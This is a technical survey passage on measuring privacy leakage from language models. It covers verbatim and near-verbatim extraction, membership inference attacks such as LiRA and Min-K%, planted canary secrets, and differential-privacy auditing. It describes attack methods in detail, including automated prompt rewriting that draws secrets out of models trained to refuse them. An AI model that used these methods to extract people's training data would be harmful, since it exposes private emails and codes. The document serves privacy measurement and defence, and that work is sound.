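Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with unlimited attempts could extract 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from an attacker who makes only a few attempts. With Pythia 2.8B, an attacker needed more than 17 attempts before the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction reached the greedy rate. Greedy decoding can misrank models too. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar open model, but under sampling GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of attempts.

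The 9.04% is an upper limit that no real attacker would reach, and it may not all be memorization. Given unlimited attempts, this kind of sampling eventually produces any text in which every token is among the model's 40 most likely choices at that step. Cooper and colleagues found that, for OLMo 2 32B, 10.4% of 50-token endings from Wikipedia articles written after the model's training cutoff met that condition.

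### Allowing small differences

An exact-match test rejects a continuation that differs from the original by one comma. *Near-verbatim* matching accepts any continuation within a chosen number of token edits, such as five in a 50-token ending. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing the passage exactly, and 14.8% and 6.7% chances of producing two slightly altered versions. It would therefore produce the passage or a close copy at least 35.8% of the time.

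The full near-verbatim probability is hard to compute because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token ending. Estimating the probability by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound because this method misses some close copies. The method takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

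A passage counted as extractable if the model had at least a 0.001 chance of reproducing it per attempt. In OLMo 2 32B, 2.57% of Wikipedia passages met this threshold with near-verbatim matching and 1.42% with exact matching. In some tests, switching from exact to near-verbatim matching raised a passage's chance from zero to over 0.85, presumably because the model reliably writes a slightly different version.

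The tolerance is a judgement, and *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* warns that arbitrary choices like this strongly affect the reported rates. The support company should choose its tolerance before seeing any results and allow edits only in the words around the code. If the template has "Your account code is" and the model writes "Your code is" before the right six digits, an exact-match test records a failure even though the fraudster has the code.

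### Text the model could have guessed

A model can also complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. Researchers usually guard against this by requiring a long match. Cooper puts the field's minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Cooper criticises a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for counting much shorter matches. The paper reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of a book. The researchers prompted the model 100 times with a detailed summary of each excerpt and counted every run of five or more words that matched the book anywhere. A book with 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily turn up in that much text by coincidence, and the summaries could also give away some of the wording. The paper didn't report the same measurement on books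 the models had never seen, so a reader can't tell how much of the 85% to 90% is memorization. Cooper accepts the paper's separate finding that the models reproduced some passages of several hundred words.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* proposes setting the threshold by a *matched comparison*:

1. Choose the training passages to test, and collect matched controls, such as Wikipedia articles from after the model's training cutoff.
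2. Fix the prompt length, the decoding method and the score before looking at any results.
3. Compute the score of every control, usually the probability of its ending given its opening, and sort the scores.
4. Choose a false-positive rate and read off the threshold. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, it is the fifth-highest control score.
5. Claim memorization only for the passages that score above the threshold.

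This works because a tested passage that was a non-member like the controls would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of beating the fifth-highest control is 5 in 5,001. In general, with N controls and a false-positive rate of α, the threshold is the control score at rank α(N + 1), rounded down. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of controls. For any one set of 5,000, the actual rate has a 95% chance of falling between about 0.03% and 0.2%.

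Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data (members) and 5,000 from 2024, after its cutoff (non-members). Given 50 tokens of context, greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of members and 1.84% of non-members. Predictability alone could therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions, though the comparison can't identify which ones. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% for members and 0.04% for non-members, and even the 0.04% came from a non-member set that turned out to contain training text.

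Short endings are easier to reproduce but provide less evidence of memorization, so scoring by probability reverses the ranking of the two lengths. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because the model assigned probabilities near 1 to some unseen endings. A 50-token ending needed only 0.0000089. After subtracting the expected false positives, the researchers could attribute 1.06% of the short endings and 2.64% of the long ones to memorization.

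The test's accuracy depends on the controls. If some controls contain training text, they raise the threshold and the test misses real memorization. If the controls are harder to predict than the tested passages would have been had the model not trained on them, the threshold is too low and the test flags passages the model hasn't memorized. The support company would have this problem if it rewrote its reply template in January and used newer emails as controls for older ones.

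Hayes and colleagues had made a simpler comparison between Enron emails and 10,000 unseen emails from a spam-filtering dataset. With 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones had a 90% chance of being extracted. The gap is large enough to suggest memorization, but the two collections probably differ in more than whether the model was trained on them.

### Memorized but out of reach

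The same approach can show that a model memorized text even if nobody could get the model to output it by sampling. Cooper and colleagues tested four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each with a book by the same author published after the model's training cutoff. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series. At small intervals through each book, they computed the probability of the next 50 tokens given the previous 50. The threshold for memorization was the highest probability in the newer book, after they removed quotations from older works such as Poe's "The Raven". Across the four pairs, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

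A probability just above 10⁻²⁷ can be evidence of memorization because a story can continue in countless ways that share a total probability of 1, so almost every particular 50-token passage is extremely improbable. To reach 10⁻²⁷, a model has to give the correct token a probability of about 0.29 on average, 50 times in a row. No passage in the newer book had a higher probability than that. If a passage in the older book has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, it is a trillion times as probable as the newer book's best, and the author's style can hardly explain that difference.

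By this standard, the model had memorized about two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%), but almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. These figures have no guaranteed false-positive rate, because each threshold depends on a single control book and another book by the same author might contain a more predictable passage. However, requiring scores 100,000 times higher only lowers the first three figures to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%, so most of the result doesn't depend on borderline passages.

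Sampling would never recover much of this text. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text *extractably memorized* only if it meets two conditions:

- its probability is above the threshold set by matched controls
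- a stated procedure outputs it with near certainty, such as 95%, within a stated number of attempts

With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met both conditions for exact copies, and 18.7% did for near-verbatim ones.

The second condition suits books better than account codes, because a fraudster who can rank all million possible codes doesn't need the model to output the right one.

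### What a failed search misses

A text that scores below the threshold may still be in the weights, because another prompt might extract it. When Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "3.14159", greedy decoding produced the first 25 digits of pi. With "pi is 3.14159", it produced 799. Pi appears on many web pages, but the prompt also mattered for much rarer text. One training page contained a list of Reddit links, each with a random six-character ID, and the researchers knew how often each link appeared. They prompted a smaller version of GPT-2 with the common opening of the links and drew 10,000 samples, but none contained a particular link that had appeared 76 times. When they added that link's ID to the prompt and searched the likely continuations more systematically, the model completed the link.

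Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited search misses. In their planted-secret tests, called CanaryBench, they fine-tuned open models on invented 16-character secrets, each linked to a project name, and trained most of the models to refuse requests for the secrets. An automated search then repeatedly rewrote its prompts to draw out each secret. After 16 queries per secret, it had missed 82% of the secrets on average, and after 256 it had still missed 51%. The search had an advantage over a real attacker because it received a score for the longest piece of the secret in each reply.

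That experiment can't show how many of the remaining secrets would ever leak. To answer that fully, Feng and Stiller wrote 4,096 prompts for each secret by combining eight options for each of four elements, such as the role the user claims to have and the format of the reply. They ran every prompt on 48 pairs of secret and model, with greedy decoding. Thirty pairs leaked on at least one prompt. A tester who picked 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, find no leaks in 41% of those thirty pairs.

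Most of the missed secrets could be extracted by only a few prompts. If a single prompt out of 4,096 works, a random selection of 256 has a 6.25% chance of including it, and the tester needs to run 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance. Choosing prompts that resembled successful ones found many more ways to extract secrets the tester had already extracted. It didn't reduce the number of leaking secrets missed, because the tester has no successful prompt to imitate until one works.

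Even running all 4,096 prompts can miss a secret. One secret never leaked when the prompts ran one at a time but leaked once when they ran in batches of eight, presumably because of tiny numerical differences. The automated search, which wasn't limited to those prompts, also recovered it. The complete test covered only two Qwen3 models, so the 41% is a poor guide to the miss rate on other models. But the probability calculation for rare leaks applies to any search that picks prompts at random.

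### Both errors in a canary test

Random secrets nearly eliminate lucky guesses. Feng and Stiller also ran their prompts on models that had never trained on the secrets, and none of the 65,536 outputs contained one. With a long random secret, the tester doesn't need a newer book by the same author as a control, because random values that were not planted in the training data serve as matched controls.

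A model is more likely to produce a short code by chance when the tester makes many attempts. Suppose each output contains one code. In 1,000 outputs, a model that never trained on a six-digit canary has at most a 0.1% chance of producing the planted code. For a four-digit canary, the chance can be as high as 10%, so with 200 canaries, up to 20 on average could appear extracted by luck alone. The company can measure how often this happens by drawing a second code for each canary, leaving it out of the training data and counting how often it appears in the same outputs. The prompts must not contain either code.

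A canary test is as likely to miss a leak as a test on any other text. If the company has the weights, it can compute q directly, so it won't miss a code by making too few attempts, but it still has to choose the prompts. The Hubble models leaked far more when the prompt contained most of the record, so the company should try several amounts of context and report the highest q with the prompt that produced it.

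Suppose the highest q for any planted code is 0.001, and the assistant lets each customer send 100 messages a day. A fraudster who sent the prompt with that q 100 times a day would have an even chance of seeing the code within a week.

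## Testing whether a document was in the training data

The contractor who copied the support company's model wants to know whether a particular email was in its training data. The attacks that test this differ mainly in how they account for text that any model would predict well.

### What each score corrects for

The simplest attack flags texts with a low loss. Its weakness is that loss usually depends far more on the text than on whether the model trained on it, as in this invented example:

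| Text | In the training data | Loss under the company's model | Loss under the public model it started from | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reply about refunds | No | 1.50 | 1.55 | 0.05 |
| Customer's rambling complaint | Yes | 3.20 | 3.40 | 0.20 |

An attacker who looks only at loss would flag the standard reply and miss the complaint.

*Zlib* scoring divides a text's total loss by its size after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program. A message that repeats one line thirty times has a low loss under any model, but it also compresses to a very small size, so it no longer stands out. This corrects only for repetition inside the text, so a famous quotation can still stand out because it compresses no better than any other sentence.

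*Min-K%* averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20%. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model gives a very low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. A refinement, *Min-K%++*, first adjusts each token's log-probability for the average and spread of the model's predictions at that point, so an improbable token counts for less where the model gave no token a high probability.

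Subtracting the loss under a reference model, as in the last column of the table, corrects more directly for how hard the text is to predict. This works best if the two models are nearly identical except that the reference model was not trained on the text.

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, uses many reference models. The attacker trains some with the text and some without it, fits a bell curve to the text's losses in each group, and computes

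LiRA score = (density of the observed loss among models trained with the text) / (density among models trained without it)

Suppose a complaint has an average loss of 3.2 in reference models trained on it and 3.4 in reference models trained without it, and the company's model gives it a loss of 3.25. If the losses in each group have a standard deviation of 0.1, a loss of 3.25 is about 2.7 times as likely if the complaint was in the training data. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it is only 1.1 times as likely. Measuring how much the loss varies between training runs therefore requires more than one reference model.

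### Tests that measured the date instead

Outsiders rarely have texts that they know were not in a released model's training data, so from 2023 many researchers chose non-members by date. They took members from sources that the developer had probably used, and non-members from text added to the same sources after the model's training cutoff. They reported AUCs of up to 0.8. Three papers from 2024 showed that such results are not evidence of leakage.

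One popular test set, WikiMIA, contrasts Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with pages from 2023 onwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built a classifier that used only the words on each page, without access to any language model. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. Similar classifiers beat the published attacks on all eight datasets tested. Wording differed even between scientific papers one month apart. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", a model released that March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a label from a conference with a March deadline.

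In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran a word-based classifier on six such datasets, which more than ten papers had used. The classifier often separated members from non-members better than the membership inference attacks did.

The effect of dates is clearest when only the non-members change. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia 12B using Wikipedia articles. Comparison with a reference model had an AUC of 0.58 when the non-members came from the same collection as the training data, and 0.80 when they were articles created from August 2023 onwards. An attacker may well want to tell old documents from new ones, but can do that by reading the documents, without using the model.

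When members and non-members came from the same collection, none of the five attacks Duan and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. They suggest this is because a model that trains once on a huge corpus may keep little trace of any one document, and because members and non-members overlap. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also occurred in the training data, compared with about 14% for the later articles.

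This overlap makes membership a poor guide to privacy. When the researchers replaced a single token in a member with a random one, the attacks flagged the altered text as a member even less often than a real non-member. Yet *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly reworded text can still contain the sensitive details. If an attack classes one version of a customer's email as a non-member, another version with the customer's phone number may still have been in the training data.

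### LiRA with 128 reference models

The 2024 results left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little to detect. Hayes and colleagues investigated this with LiRA, using 128 reference models for each attack, a number few real attackers could afford to train. Their largest models had about a billion parameters and were trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed collection, so an attack could not use dates or sources to tell members from non-members.

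The attack clearly beat guessing, but not by much. When each model made one pass through an amount of data suited to its size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters (0.699) and was 0.553 for the largest model. The larger models also trained on more text, so these results don't show that size protects privacy. When every model trained on the same amount of text, the attack worked better on the larger ones.

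Increasing the number of reference models from four to 64 raised the AUC against a 140-million-parameter model from 0.594 to 0.678, but going from 128 to 256 made almost no difference. Less typical training, particularly repetition, raised the AUC above 0.7. Ten passes through the same data increased it from 0.573 to 0.797.

Results for individual texts were also unstable. For many texts that were in the training data, the chance of a correct result was close to 50%, and training on the same data in a different random order could change the result.

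Of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores, 713 were members. None of these was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership scores don't help much with extraction either. Al Sahili and colleagues generated 20 continuations of each training passage and used various membership scores to pick the true one. The best scores were marginally better than choosing the continuation with the highest probability, and Min-K%++ was worse.

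### A coin flip for each pair of documents

LiRA's reference models were small and trained from scratch. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a released model with an almost perfect reference. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero. The institute published the model as it was before this last stage, along with the data and the information needed to reconstruct the data's order. Banaei and colleagues re-ran the stage in the same order but replaced 0.2% of the data chunks with documents they had chosen. The institute's own run therefore shows roughly what the model would have been without those documents.

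The researchers arranged their candidate documents in 7,814 pairs, matched on source, length and how well the model already predicted them. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where the chosen document appeared once. The researchers searched the earlier training data for long passages shared with these documents and replaced the candidates that overlapped.

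A single training pass over a document raised its log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 per token more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The document used for training gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether one particular document was in the training data, because the difference varies a lot from pair to pair (standard deviation 0.0309) and an attacker with a single document has no partner to compare it with.

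The researchers tried four levels of access to a reference model, with one threshold for all documents.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same run without the documents | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| The same recipe and data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None, using Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
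| None, using loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| None, using zlib | 0.517 | 1.2% |

No real attacker has the first reference model. To build the second, an attacker would have to repeat the whole training stage with the developer's exact data, which is possible only for very open models. Attacks without a reference model do badly because they mostly measure how hard a text is to predict, and the pairing made members and non-members equally hard to predict.

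The 3.8% also depends on using the same threshold for every kind of document. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from scientific papers, and the model's predictions of other scientific papers improved too. Papers outside the training data gained an average of 0.0421 per token, while StackExchange posts in the training data gained only about 0.032, so a threshold high enough to exclude most of those papers also excludes most of the posts. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack identified 52.0% of the StackExchange posts but still only 5.5% of the full-length papers, and 16.5% over all sources. Adjusting for how much each document's score varies from token to token raised the overall figure to 31.4%.

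The posts gained about as much from training as the papers did, but their scores varied less, which makes it easier to tell whether a post was in the training data. The support company's short, templated emails are probably more like forum posts than scientific papers, so they are probably easier to detect as well.

These figures come from one fairly small model. The inserted documents also began at the start of a training window, which may have made them easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues planned the simple comparison in advance but added the separate thresholds and the adjustment later, so the results that use them need confirmation more than the 3.8% does.

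### Repetition and later training

Some papers appeared more than once. The average gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, and detection rose with it.

| Copies | Average gain per token over the partner | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The last column is approximate because each of the higher counts has roughly 100 pairs, so one or two non-members determine the threshold. But most of these papers became detectable between four and eight copies. If a customer's messages quote the same long thread eight times, that thread may be detectable too.

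The model forgot much of what it had learned from a single copy. Banaei and colleagues measured the gain after every 1,000 updates. For documents placed in the first 4,000 of almost 24,000 updates, the gain peaked at 0.084, and 21% of that remained at the end of training. For documents placed after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.022, and 82% remained. The final gain was about 0.018 in both cases because the higher learning rate early in training offset the longer time for forgetting. A tester who examined only the finished model would therefore wrongly conclude that it forgets nothing. With a different learning-rate schedule, as in the bank-question experiments, the two effects might not cancel.

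Before release, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. When the researchers applied the institute's full recipe for this to both models, 89% of the average gain remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, while the share of training documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate hardly changed, at 4.7%. The AUC fell most for the most exposed documents, dropping from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts. This training therefore reduces the risk for some people but can't be relied on to remove the evidence that a document was in the training data.

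### From one document to a collection

Small gains that can't settle the case of one document add up over many. For a collection, the tester subtracts each partner's gain from the chosen document's and checks whether the average difference is above zero. If d is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed is about

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

The first number sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the second sets the chance of detecting real training at 80%. For documents that appeared once, d was 0.71, which gives 12.3, so 13 pairs are enough. The test needs 14 pairs if the reference model was trained in a different order. It needs 87 if the reference is the published model from before the stage.

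A false-alarm rate of one in twenty is too high for an accusation in court. By the same formula, lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 31 pairs with the best reference.

The test needs comparable documents that were not used in training, and these are hard to find. The researchers had them because they chose at random, before training, which documents to leave out. A newspaper rarely has such documents to compare with its archive, and poorly matched substitutes can make the test badly wrong. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts, none of which had been used in this training stage, and the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection doesn't help, because the difference between papers and posts affects every document in the same direction and doesn't average out.

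The same applies to the customer with forty emails. Comparing those emails with forty from a different company might show only that the model had learned the support company's style. A fair comparison would use emails to the same company that the company had randomly left out of training.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually leaves more evidence because the training set is small, the model is often trained on it several times, and the attacker may be able to download the public model it started from. The starting model was a weak reference for OLMo 2 because the later training included 50 billion tokens of other text. It is a better reference for the support company's model, whose later training used only the company's own emails.

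Recent attacks on fine-tuned models do better because they don't average the loss over the whole text. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* that the largest drops in loss occur on words common to the whole dataset, where loss falls as much for non-members as for members. A few such words can dominate an average. Their attack slides windows of various lengths along the text and counts how many have a lower loss under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model. Across eleven datasets, it identified 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack.

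Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, looked only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Where the prediction is right, both models usually give the token a high probability already, so training has little to change. Their score adds up the increases in log-probability at the wrong predictions and divides the total by the sum of the decreases. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 short passages of news text and tested them against 10,000 withheld passages. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack caught the following shares:

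| Model | All weights trained | Small adapter (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

A single pass was enough to catch 54.1% in a smaller test on GPT-2 XL with all the weights trained. The adapter results apply to only one adapter size, and larger adapters can memorize more.

The detection rate depends heavily on the choice of score. On the fully fine-tuned GPT-2, subtracting the loss under the original model detected only 14.7% of the same passages. Mitchell and colleagues scored their canaries in essentially this way, so a company that copies their method could underestimate how many of its canaries and customers' emails an attacker could detect.

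### How often a flagged document is a member

How far an attacker can trust a flag depends partly on the base rate b, the share of the attacker's candidates that really were in the training data:

share of flagged documents that are members = (true-positive rate × b) / (true-positive rate × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

If half of 10,000 candidates were members, the OLMo 2 attack with the best reference model would flag 190 of the 5,000 members (3.8%) and 50 of the 5,000 non-members (1%), so 79% of its flags would be correct. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 4% of its flags would be correct. The table also includes two stronger attacks at the same false-positive rate.

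| Attack | Members caught | Half are members | One in 20 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, one copy, one threshold | 3.8% | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| OLMo 2, StackExchange posts with their own threshold | 52.0% | 98% | 73% | 34% |
| Llama 2, fully fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99% | 84% | 50% |

If members are rare, even an attack that catches nearly all of them can be wrong about half the documents it flags. A stricter threshold solves this problem for the attack on Llama 2, which still caught 98.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one document in a hundred were a member, about 91% of its flags would be correct. It doesn't solve the problem for the attack on OLMo 2, which caught only 0.19% of members at the same false-positive rate.

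A missing flag is even less informative than a flag. If half the candidates are members, a document that the OLMo 2 attack doesn't flag still has a 49% chance of being a member. So the support company can't use a negative result from this attack to assure a customer that their email wasn't in the training data.

An attacker's prior knowledge of the training data may matter more than a membership inference attack. A contractor who knows that a company trained its model on nearly all its emails from 2025 can guess that a given email from that year was included, without querying the model. The attack is more useful when the company trained on only a selection of its emails.

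### Which claims the evidence supports

| | One document | A collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Usually too weak for a document that appeared once. Much stronger after four to eight copies, and for short posts if the attacker has a very close reference model and similar non-members | Strong with a few dozen documents, given fair non-members and a close reference model |
| Fine-tuning | Often strong when all the weights are trained. Anywhere from negligible to substantial with a small adapter | Probably stronger than for one document, but the two fine-tuning studies above tested only single texts |

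The pretraining row combines results from two studies, one of models with up to a billion parameters trained from scratch and one of the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. Neither study shows how detectable a document is after appearing once in the pretraining of a much larger model. The Hubble experiments used larger models but only a simple loss attack. An attack that used a close reference model might have revealed more about the biographies that appeared once.

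### Why canaries are easier to detect

Canaries avoid the errors of the early evaluations if the developer randomly chooses which ones to plant and which to leave out. Banaei and colleagues' coin flips serve the same purpose for real documents.

A canary, however, usually produces a much stronger signal than a real document seen once. Testers often plant many copies, and eight copies of a paper produced about seven times the gain of one. They may also choose secrets that are easy to memorize, as Panda and colleagues did, and use the exact model from before fine-tuning as the reference. The stronger signal is useful for testing a differential-privacy guarantee, but it is little help in estimating how many ordinary emails an attacker could identify.

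Unusual text is not necessarily easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues also inserted single copies of shuffled text, random tokens and model-written text. On average, these gained more than twice as much per token as the scientific papers (0.056 against 0.023), but their AUC was lower (0.645 against 0.718) because scores for some of them varied widely between training runs.

The support company can also use randomization to measure how detectable its customers' emails are. It would leave a random sample out of the fine-tuning set before training, then compare the scores of the emails it used with those it left out. Such random splits are among the remedies that Meeus and colleagues propose in their 2024 review. The company should draw the sample by customer rather than by email. Otherwise, a withheld email may share its signature and half its text with emails in the training data, making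 the two groups look more alike than they should.

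## Comparing canary results with a differential privacy guarantee

Someone may later invent a better attack than any the support company tries on its model. *Differential privacy* limits what an attacker can learn about a single record, even with an attack nobody has invented yet. The company has to change how it trains the model to get this protection. A mathematical proof gives the limit, and canaries can help check whether it holds.

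### What epsilon and delta mean

Suppose the company trains either on all its emails or on all but one. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every set S of possible models satisfies

probability of a model in S with the email ≤ e^ε × probability of a model in S without it + δ

The same must hold if "with" and "without" are swapped, and it must hold for any email and any collection of other emails. With an ε of 1, including one email can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from rare exceptions allowed by δ. Developers therefore set δ very low, for example at one in 100,000.

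The usual training method is *DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It works with each email's *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss for that email. Every update has four steps:

1. Pick a random batch, giving each email the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute each email's gradient separately, and scale down any gradient longer than a fixed limit C.
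3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that the noisy total suggests will lower the loss.

The scaling in step 2, called *clipping*, stops any single email from shifting the total by more than C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The developer then calculates the privacy loss over all the updates. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives an approximation in which one measure of this loss grows with the number of updates and the square of the chance of inclusion, and shrinks with the square of σ.

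The noise also makes the model worse. In experiments by Panda and colleagues, training with a guarantee of ε = 4 raised perplexity on ordinary conversations from 16.1 to 22.5. Developers are tempted to accept a large ε to avoid this kind of loss.

### From epsilon to an attack

Let S be the set of models for which a membership attack flags a particular email. The probability of getting a model in S is the true-positive rate if the company trained on the email, and the false-positive rate if it didn't. The definition therefore gives the inequality used earlier to interpret exposure, with δ added:

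true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the definition to the models on which the attack raises no flag gives a similar minimum for how often it misses a member. The table combines the two limits, ignoring δ. The last column is for an attacker guessing whether the email was in the training data when both answers are equally likely.

| ε | Most members any attack can catch at a 1% false-positive rate | Best possible accuracy |
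|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 puts almost no limit on membership inference, but it can still protect a random code. If the company trains without the email that contains a six-digit code, a fraudster with five login attempts has a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of guessing it. Training on the email can multiply that chance by at most e⁸ (about 2,981), to 1.5%. With an ε of 2, the limit is about 0.004%. Both limits assume that the code appears in only one email.

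A tester can also use the inequality in reverse, to work out how large ε must be given the results of an attack:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

If an attack correctly identifies 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, ε is at least ln(20), or about 3. A developer who promised an ε of 2 would seem to have made a mistake.

The rates are only estimates, though. Suppose they come from 3,000 independent trials with the tested record and 3,000 without it, and the attack raises 600 correct flags and 30 false ones. The lower bound on ε is then about 2.6 at 95% confidence. With 100 trials of each kind, 20 correct flags and one false one, it drops to about 0.8.

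The number of trials also limits the lower bound on ε that even a perfect attack can establish. If 3,000 independent trials produce no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Even if the attack caught every member, the tester could conclude only that ε is at least ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9. The true ε might be far higher, but showing that would take more trials.

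### Auditing with many training runs

The most direct way to get independent trials is to train a new model for each one. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* describes how Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) did this. They built two datasets that differ in k records, trained many models on each, and measured how often an attack reported the extra records in each group of models. They then adjusted the two rates for sampling error, took the logarithm of their ratio and divided it by k to get a lower bound on ε. With 500 models per dataset and one differing record, even a perfect attack could establish only that ε is at least 4.54, at 99% confidence.

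The experiments used small classification models and planted examples designed to have a strong effect despite clipping. The measured privacy loss was about ten times as high as earlier methods could show, and within about a factor of ten of the proven limits.

Training most language models a thousand times would cost far too much. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reduces the number of runs by using knowledge of how DP-SGD works, and encourages developers to audit their software routinely. If an audit shows an ε of 3 for training that should have an ε of at most 2, there is probably an error in the proof or the code. Canary tests are most conclusive when they disprove a guarantee, because one successful attack is enough to do so.

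### Auditing with one training run

Steinke and colleagues developed the one-run audit mentioned earlier, in which a coin flip decides whether to include each canary. The tester guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about those in between. If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance that each guess is right to

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

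This is the accuracy in the last column of the table above. For example, 75 correct guesses out of 100 suggest an ε of about 1.1, since e^1.1 / (1 + e^1.1) is 0.75. Some of those guesses may have been lucky, so the 95% confidence lower bound on ε is smaller, at about 0.7.

An auditor can't treat 3,000 canaries in one model as 3,000 independent trials, because the same training noise affects all their scores. Steinke and colleagues prove a limit on the total number of correct guesses that holds despite this dependence. On an image classifier with a guarantee of ε = 4, their method measured an ε of 1.8 when the auditor could see every intermediate version of the model.

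One-run audits take less computation but usually give a weaker result. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that their bounds can be looser than those from audits with many runs. This is partly because canaries in the same model can interfere with one another, which Dagréou and colleagues try to reduce.

Panda and colleagues used the one-run method on language models. They created 1,000 canaries, planted about half, and made 100 guesses from the finished model's token probabilities. The guarantee was always ε = 4, and the best canaries gave a measured ε of about 1. The table shows results for GPT-2 at 95% confidence. Each lower row differs from the top row only in the way described.

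| Audit | Measured ε |
|---|---|
| New-token canaries, each seen about 100 times, with the loss on the secret only | 0.84 |
| Rare token pairs as secrets | 1.29 |
| Random secrets | 0.05 |
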